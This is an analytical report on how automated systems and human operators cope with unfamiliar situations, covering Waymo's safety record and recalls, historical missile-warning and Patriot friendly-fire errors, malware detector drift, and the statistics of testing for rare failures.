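DARPA designed its SAIL-ON programme, announced in 2019, to test whether systems could notice and handle changes that nobody had told them about. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics tasks based on the programme's ideas, defines novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in a system's model of the world. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels at which this can happen: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Teams also graded each novelty as easy, medium or hard.

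One test environment was the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator had each team's program play 100 games in a row against three simpler programs. During one game, the evaluator changed something without warning and kept the change for the remaining games. The program had to detect the change and keep winning.

Chance makes a change hard to detect. Suppose a game changes so that its die never lands on 1. A fair die goes ten rolls without a 1 about 16% of the time, so a program that raised the alarm at that point would often be wrong. After 25 rolls the chance falls to about 1%, but by then the program has played many turns as if the die were fair.

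*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results. The novelties were new classes of object, changed attributes or changed ways of representing the game:

| Novelty | Detection rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Changed attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% |
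| Changed representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time, so the hard new classes removed nearly all of the program's advantage. The program missed most of the hard changes in representation but still won more often than usual, presumably because those changes didn't affect its strategy or happened to help it. A commander who judged the program only by its wins would not have known that it had missed them.

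This team detected 75% of the hard attribute changes, while the best competing team detected only 20%. These results come from specialised game programs in 2021, so they are weak evidence about current language models. The programme's researchers also wanted to use its methods outside games. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) matched the programme's types of novelty to military situations so that the Navy could test systems in the same way.

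### How well people notice

People can also miss something obviously out of place, especially when they are looking for something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. An automatic detector applies the same check to every image regardless of the task, so it might well have flagged the gorilla. But the gorilla was irrelevant to the radiologists' job, so the result doesn't show how often they miss an unfamiliar disease.

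People have the advantage when they can compare a situation with a broad understanding of how things should be, as Petrov did. *Knowing When Not to Answer* cites a 2023 study in which people were also better than the language models of the time at recognising questions that had no answer.

Human confidence is often badly calibrated as well. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value fell outside the range more than 40% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters do much better. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70% of those days. They find out the next day whether they were right, hundreds of times a year. An officer on missile watch may see many false alarms but has no real attack to compare them with.

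## Deployed systems in situations nobody planned for

Researchers running a test choose when a system meets something unfamiliar and record the result, but nobody makes that choice for systems in daily use, and many of their failures never become public. Driverless cars are the main exception, because American companies must report their crashes and researchers can compare these with human drivers' crashes in the same cities. Driverless cars, battlefield recognition software and many malware detectors depend heavily on learned models. The computers involved in the best-known errors in missile warning and air defence instead applied rules that engineers had written.

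### Driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of March 2026 its cars had covered 220.6 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo publishes its crash rates per million miles beside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
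|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since some parts of a city have more crashes than others. For reported injuries, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. If it did so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the human rate before the adjustment was about 2.66, and the reduction measured against that rate would still be 73%. The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 50 that human drivers would have had.

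The gap between Waymo and human drivers depends heavily on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 13. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 139 and 73. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of the period from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and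 in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This method probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people report only about half of all crashes.

The comparison also favours Waymo in other ways. According to TechSpot, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. Waymo's cars also drove nearly half their miles without passengers, so often nobody was in the car to be injured.

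*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the older cars in the human average seem to make little difference. The study is not independent, because Waymo took part in it with the insurer Swiss Re.

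The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on ordinary city streets. But the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo began operating in 2025, and crash rates don't include incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo designed its software to do this and also to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. These two aims did not conflict until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

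Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the failures to that change, in a release dated 20 August 2025. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the children's stop signal was still active. A familiar situation became a problem because the update had changed how the software interpreted it in every car that ran the release.

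Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the whole fleet by 17 November. By then, the cars had received 12 citations. In December the company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the update had made them better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. It then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker incorrectly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car had handled its uncertainty as its designers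 intended, by waiting and asking a person.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’* reports a survey in which 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes in a single day, or more than one for every two drivers. School Bus Fleet (2026) reports that the survey's organisers estimate 38.4 million illegal passes a year. These figures alone do not show whether Waymo's cars do better, because that depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered.

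Whether the repair worked is also in dispute. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, so the company's cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

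The engineers had not prepared for so many cars to send requests at once. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at the junctions, which made the traffic jams worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

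An example with invented numbers shows why the trouble came on so quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Waits stay short if 18 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. Passing a doubtful case to a person works only while someone is free to take it, and a widespread emergency produces many doubtful cases at once.

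Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. It says that these stops include ordinary traffic delays and that the cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. SFCTA, the city's transport planning authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area, so SFCTA probably counted stops as cars.

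The city reported more serious consequences than the company did. At least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how many remote workers it has for each car.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes address power outages. Safety researcher Philip Koopman raised a different scenario, telling Reuters, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem" (Roy, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). He and automation specialist Missy Cummings want operators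 to meet additional requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size.

### Floods, roadworks and repairs that did not hold

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. Reasoning models fail in a similar way when they detect that a question lacks information but answer it anyway. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

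Freeway construction zones have caused more persistent trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

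A passenger who was in a Waymo that month told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. Waymo took its cars off the freeways again, updated the software and returned on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's recall filing. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that one reason was a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. None of the construction-zone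 events caused a collision. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, and was still working on a remedy when it announced a new recall on 20 November.

Another recall announced that day concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, and once the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped applying it once the officer was out of sight. Few human drivers would forget the officer after a few seconds. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

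In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman questioned how the company validates its repairs. He asked whether a move towards end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system handles the whole task from sensors to steering, makes reliable fixes harder, but he did not claim to know. The failed fixes resemble the failed defences of Go programs, which learned to counter particular examples of a trap but not the trap in general. But the freeway recall involved problems of priority as well as recognition, so training on more pictures of cones might not be enough.

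Some emergencies suit a machine better than a human driver. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the collision, but the company's comparison is plausible because the task was to detect a person and brake at once, which requires fast reactions but no understanding of why the child was there.

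The comparison with humans is weakest for roadworks. People also drive into construction zones, but Waymo's published benchmark excludes freeways, so California's ban doesn't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers there. The ban does show that neither the regulator nor, apparently, the company had learned from the cars' excellent record on city streets how they would behave in freeway construction zones.

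### Tanks in snow and wooden launchers

Armies publish nothing comparable to the crash reports, so there is little evidence on battlefield recognition. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in images. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30%. These results are too old to describe current software, and a fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in snow.

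People are easy to deceive when an opponent knows what they are looking for. In 2022 Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian drone crews mistook them for real launchers and reported their positions, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but the method exploits a weakness that people and learned models share. Because a launcher is so valuable, an outline of the right shape can be enough to prompt an attack.

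New equipment presents the opposite problem, a real target that doesn't look like one. From 2024, Russian crews covered tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones. This is covariate shift, and a model that relies on a turret and a barrel may miss the tank. A soldier who has never seen such a shed can still infer from its tracks and movement that there is a vehicle underneath.

Developers can retrain their models once they have pictures of the new vehicle, and the war produces many. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. But someone still has to label the new vehicles, train and check a new version of the model, and load it onto drones at the front. The disguise keeps working in the meantime, and the enemy can change it again. Ukraine's developers can repeat this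 cycle because the same army attacks every day, but they would have no such footage in the first week of a different war.

### How malware detectors age

Malware detectors face the same race, and researchers have measured it better. A fair test trains the detector on older samples and tests it on newer ones. If researchers instead mix samples from several years and split them at random, the detector trains on some malware that is newer than the malware in the test. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *TESSERACT* that this mistake, along with unrealistic proportions of malware, had inflated published scores of up to 0.99.

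Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) did this in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. They trained a detector on a year of Android apps and then tested it on later ones. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

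A detector whose alarms are 90% correct has an F1 of 0.76 if it catches about 66% of malware. Another detector could reach the same score by catching more malware and raising more false alarms, so a defender can't tell from the score alone whether to expect more missed malware or more false alarms.

The team's remedy was to have analysts label a limited number of the new samples that the detector was most uncertain about, and to retrain the detector regularly. Compared with the best earlier method, this cut the share of missed malware from 14% to 9% and the share of harmless apps flagged from 0.86% to 0.48%. But the method depended on the detector being uncertain about new malware, so a sample it confidently took for harmless might never reach an analyst.

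AI systems have done better at finding undiscovered flaws in programs than the ageing of detectors might suggest. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems that used language models searched real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of the inserted flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. A new flaw can be of a familiar type, and a system can often confirm that it exists by making the program crash. A detector has no such check when it classifies an unknown file as malicious or safe.

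Human defenders also miss attacks that don't fit their expectations. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update of SolarWinds network software, and thousands of organisations installed it because it came from a trusted supplier. The update looked familiar to both software and people, and the attack went undetected for months. The security company FireEye uncovered it that December after its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account and asked the employee, who said the phone was not his.

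### Petrov's false alarm

The programs in the Soviet satellite warning system of 1983 applied fixed criteria to sensor data and had not learned from examples. The system's designers chose orbits that gave the satellites a shallow-angle view of American missile fields, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against black space.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, sunlight reflected off high clouds met these criteria. The system reported one missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

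The small size of the attack and the newness of the system were only part of his reason for doubting the alarm. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence at first, because radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon, but it became stronger as the minutes passed. He also spoke of "a funny feeling" in his gut, and in later interviews he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. He judged that the report didn't fit what he knew about nuclear war and reported a malfunction while still unsure, without having worked out that sunlight had caused the alarm.

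Soviet engineers reportedly dealt with the cause later by checking such signals against a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov's success supports only limited conclusions. Most of the details come from his own memory, and the decision to launch was never his alone, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed on the warning as genuine. He is also famous because he was right. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defence officers had tracked Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into their airspace, and taken it for an American spy plane. A fighter shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization's second investigation, in 1993, found that the officers had not made every effort to identify it. Petrov and the air defence officers both faced something unusual in the same tense month, but only Petrov questioned the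 first interpretation.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system also used fixed rules to classify targets, mainly by how they flew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

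Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types used around the world, although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so it had no good way to check with other units.

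The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their procedures, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew added little protection because they lacked the information and training to challenge the computer's classification.

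On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had kept launchers on standby after the first loss. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired.

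In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had in mind, but in Iraq friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, a label shift that had lethal consequences. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such mistakes in 41,000 flights, almost half the number of real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

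More human control would not have prevented the US Navy's worst error of this kind. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing. Crew members who expected a fighter to attack reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered the crew to fire. All 290 people on Iran Air flight 655 died. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system's recorded data contradicted the crew's reports. It attributed the error to stress and to crew members unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

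## What testing can show about rare and unfamiliar cases

A Patriot battery that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have had a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test flights without an error. To be confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000, testers would have needed about 30,000 flights in a row without an error.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, testers usually look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

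(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three says that if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials give an upper bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. One failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

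Testers call this a 95% confidence bound. It means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). The phrase is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is better than the bound.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

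That is the minimum, and it assumes a perfect record. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving they were safer, which would take the hundred cars 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety through test-driving alone before selling the cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 11-billion-mile estimate, since about 100 people would die over that distance. But the formula clearly fails for a car with 80% fewer deaths, where it gives about 180 million miles, less than the 275 million required even with a perfect record.

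Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's minimum, but not without a death. According to a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Counting that death, regardless of fault, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate in 2013. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not yet driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

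Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to assess. In three cities Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death. The bounds and the last column below are calculated from its figures:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Chance of no such crash at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |
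| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.004% |

All three records are perfect, but only two show that Waymo does better than human drivers. The Atlanta record doesn't, because human drivers would have had about a one in seven chance of matching it.

Zhao's team replied to RAND that nobody tests a car without already knowing something about it. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before road testing, that their car causes at most a hundredth of the deaths human drivers do, which is odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the road tests only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance of doing that, while the much safer car would almost certainly do it. If the engineers are only 10% sure at the start, the odds have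 to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

Developers can gain such confidence with a simple, separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check it by conventional methods. It is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in a model that judges an adversary's intentions. A researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues made the general point in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand.

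### Why the bound covers only cases like those tested

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the system will meet in use. If testers draw from a narrower range, the bound applies only to that range. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's caution that it practically never snows where its cars drive. The 271 million miles therefore contain almost no information about how the cars drive in snow.

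Suppose a system passes all 1,000 trials in a test, ten of which involve jammed sensors. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%, but only those ten trials measure its failure rate under jamming, and ten passes are consistent with a rate of up to 26%. With no jamming trials, the upper bound would be 100%. If jamming is much more common in war than in the test, the mixture formula from the start of this report gives most of the weight to the failure rate under jamming, which testers know least about.

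Trials also have to be independent, and the system has to stay the same throughout. If the system recognises a thousand variants of one scripted attack by the same feature, they provide little more evidence than one trial. Zhao's team points out that developers update driverless cars while they collect the miles, so strictly speaking the count should start again after each important change. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses came after tens of millions of miles with earlier versions.

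### An alarm for an event that almost never happens

Early warning adds a problem that would remain even if testers knew every error rate exactly. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a real attack comes on one day in ten million, that the system detects it almost without fail, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

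P(attack, given an alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm on any day)

Over ten million days there will be one real alarm and about 1,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand is therefore real, although the system is right on 99.99% of days. Improving that ratio requires reducing false alarms, because detection is already nearly perfect.

Now suppose that conditions change and false alarms become ten times as frequent, perhaps because an adversary has moved its forces in ways the system has never seen. An alarm is then real only once in 10,000 times. However, a crisis also makes an attack more likely. If the daily chance rises to one in 1,000, the result is very different:

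| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm on one day in 10,000 | False alarm on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million (quiet period) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 (crisis) | 91% | 50% |

As with the phishing filter, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how common attacks are. But nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, or know beforehand what the false-alarm rate will be in a crisis. In a crisis, the rise in false alarms would lower the chance that an alarm is real from 91% to about 50%, and the officer on duty would have no way to tell that the false-alarm rate had changed.

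Even the peacetime false-alarm rate is hard to establish. By the rule of three, showing that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 10,000 takes 30,000 days without a false alarm, or about 82 years.

A second, independent warning system would help. If it has the same error rates and also raises the alarm, the odds that the alarm is real in the quiet period rise from 1:1,000 to 10:1, or a 91% probability. This is why Petrov cared whether ground radar had confirmed the launches in 1983. But if whatever fools the first system also fools the second half the time, that probability is only about 0.2%.

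### Copies that fail together

A government that installs one model at 50 posts will get the same errors at all of them. Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user but leave everyone worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would, because its failures coincide.

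How much a group of forecasters is worth depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone is wrong on the same questions. N forecasters are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this by having ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. Forty copies did no better than ten. The formula explains why, since as N grows the result approaches 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4.

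Combining different models helped more than combining copies of one model. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation came from the training stage in which developers teach a model to give the answers people prefer. In one model with 70 billion weights, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, which made a second copy less useful as a check on the first.

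These were small or older open models, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which models may have picked up from the same web pages. There is similar evidence for commercial models, but it is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By that definition, two forecasters who both gave every event a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, however they reached that figure, so sensible human forecasters would also score high. A better measure is how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from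 different companies do this more often than expected by chance, and warns that counting suppliers can overstate how varied a set of models is.

Human operators may vary more in their mistakes than models do, as the people in the image tests did. But officers who use the same manual, watch the same screen and fear the same threat can also make the same mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. An agency could measure this by giving the same difficult cases to its officers and its models, then counting how often the officers make the same mistakes as each other and how often the models do.

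### Simulations, stress tests and deliberate attacks

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and accelerated testing. These methods can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a car risks causing a death in only one mile out of 10,000. If testers stage only those dangerous miles, 30,000 trials without a death support the same claim as 300 million ordinary miles without one.

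The saving depends on knowing which miles are dangerous, and designers can only simulate dangers that they have thought of. Let u be the share of real situations that the simulator leaves out. After n clean simulated runs, the most that testers can claim is

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

because the system might fail in every situation that was left out. Three million clean runs give a bound of one in a million if u is zero. If u is 1%, the bound is just over 1%, or 10,000 times as high, and further runs barely lower it. Nor can the simulator reveal what u is. Before the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's engineers had thought of dark traffic lights but not of the flood of requests to remote staff.

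Random testing is even less informative when an opponent is searching for failures. If a system fails on one input in a million, an opponent who can try three million random inputs on a copy has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If they find one, they can use it at any time. A guided search, like the one that beat KataGo, may need far fewer attempts. Secrecy helps the defender, because an adversary would have to steal or imitate a warning system before searching it this way.

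Defenders can run the same search, which security specialists call red-teaming. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo on nuclear command systems, recommends simulated attacks on both the AI and its operators. It also recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would have been useful for the Patriot crews. Red-teaming is a very good way to prove that a weakness exists. If it finds nothing, that is encouraging only to the extent that the testers were as capable and persistent as the real opponent. The memo describes testing against known attacks, but a real opponent may use new ones.

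### Learning from use

Because some uncertainty would remain after every test, Kalra and Paddock also proposed pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Waymo's expansion roughly followed this pattern. California imposed its freeway ban in response to minor failures, before a serious one occurred.

A missile-warning model could start in a similar way, running beside the existing system for years without anyone acting on its output. False alarms would then be harmless and informative. Ten years without a false alarm would support a rate below about one day in 1,200. But the trial would include no real attack and perhaps no serious crisis, so the lower row of the table above would remain as uncertain as before. Unlike driverless cars, nuclear warning systems may not produce many small failures for every grave one.

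### People are untested too

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that nobody has tested human judgement in a nuclear war either. The nearest thing to a test covers a different task, carrying out launch orders. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. Hayes's organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act. It requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time.

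Planners use that estimate to spot trends, but they leave it out when they calculate how reliably a weapon will reach its target. Hayes gives an example with assumed numbers (the real values are secret). If a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85% of the time, the true figure is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, but the planners would use 90%.

He doubts that any single figure could be meaningful, citing a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary. In a nuclear war, aircraft would fly out of range, batteries would run down and ground stations would be destroyed, so the chance of getting a message through would change from minute to minute. Crews would also improvise, but letting them do so in realistic peacetime tests would weaken the procedures that prevent an unauthorised launch. Peacetime tests therefore can't cover the system that would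 operate in war. The instruction also has no measures for AI, such as false-alarm rates or resistance to misleading inputs, though Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020.

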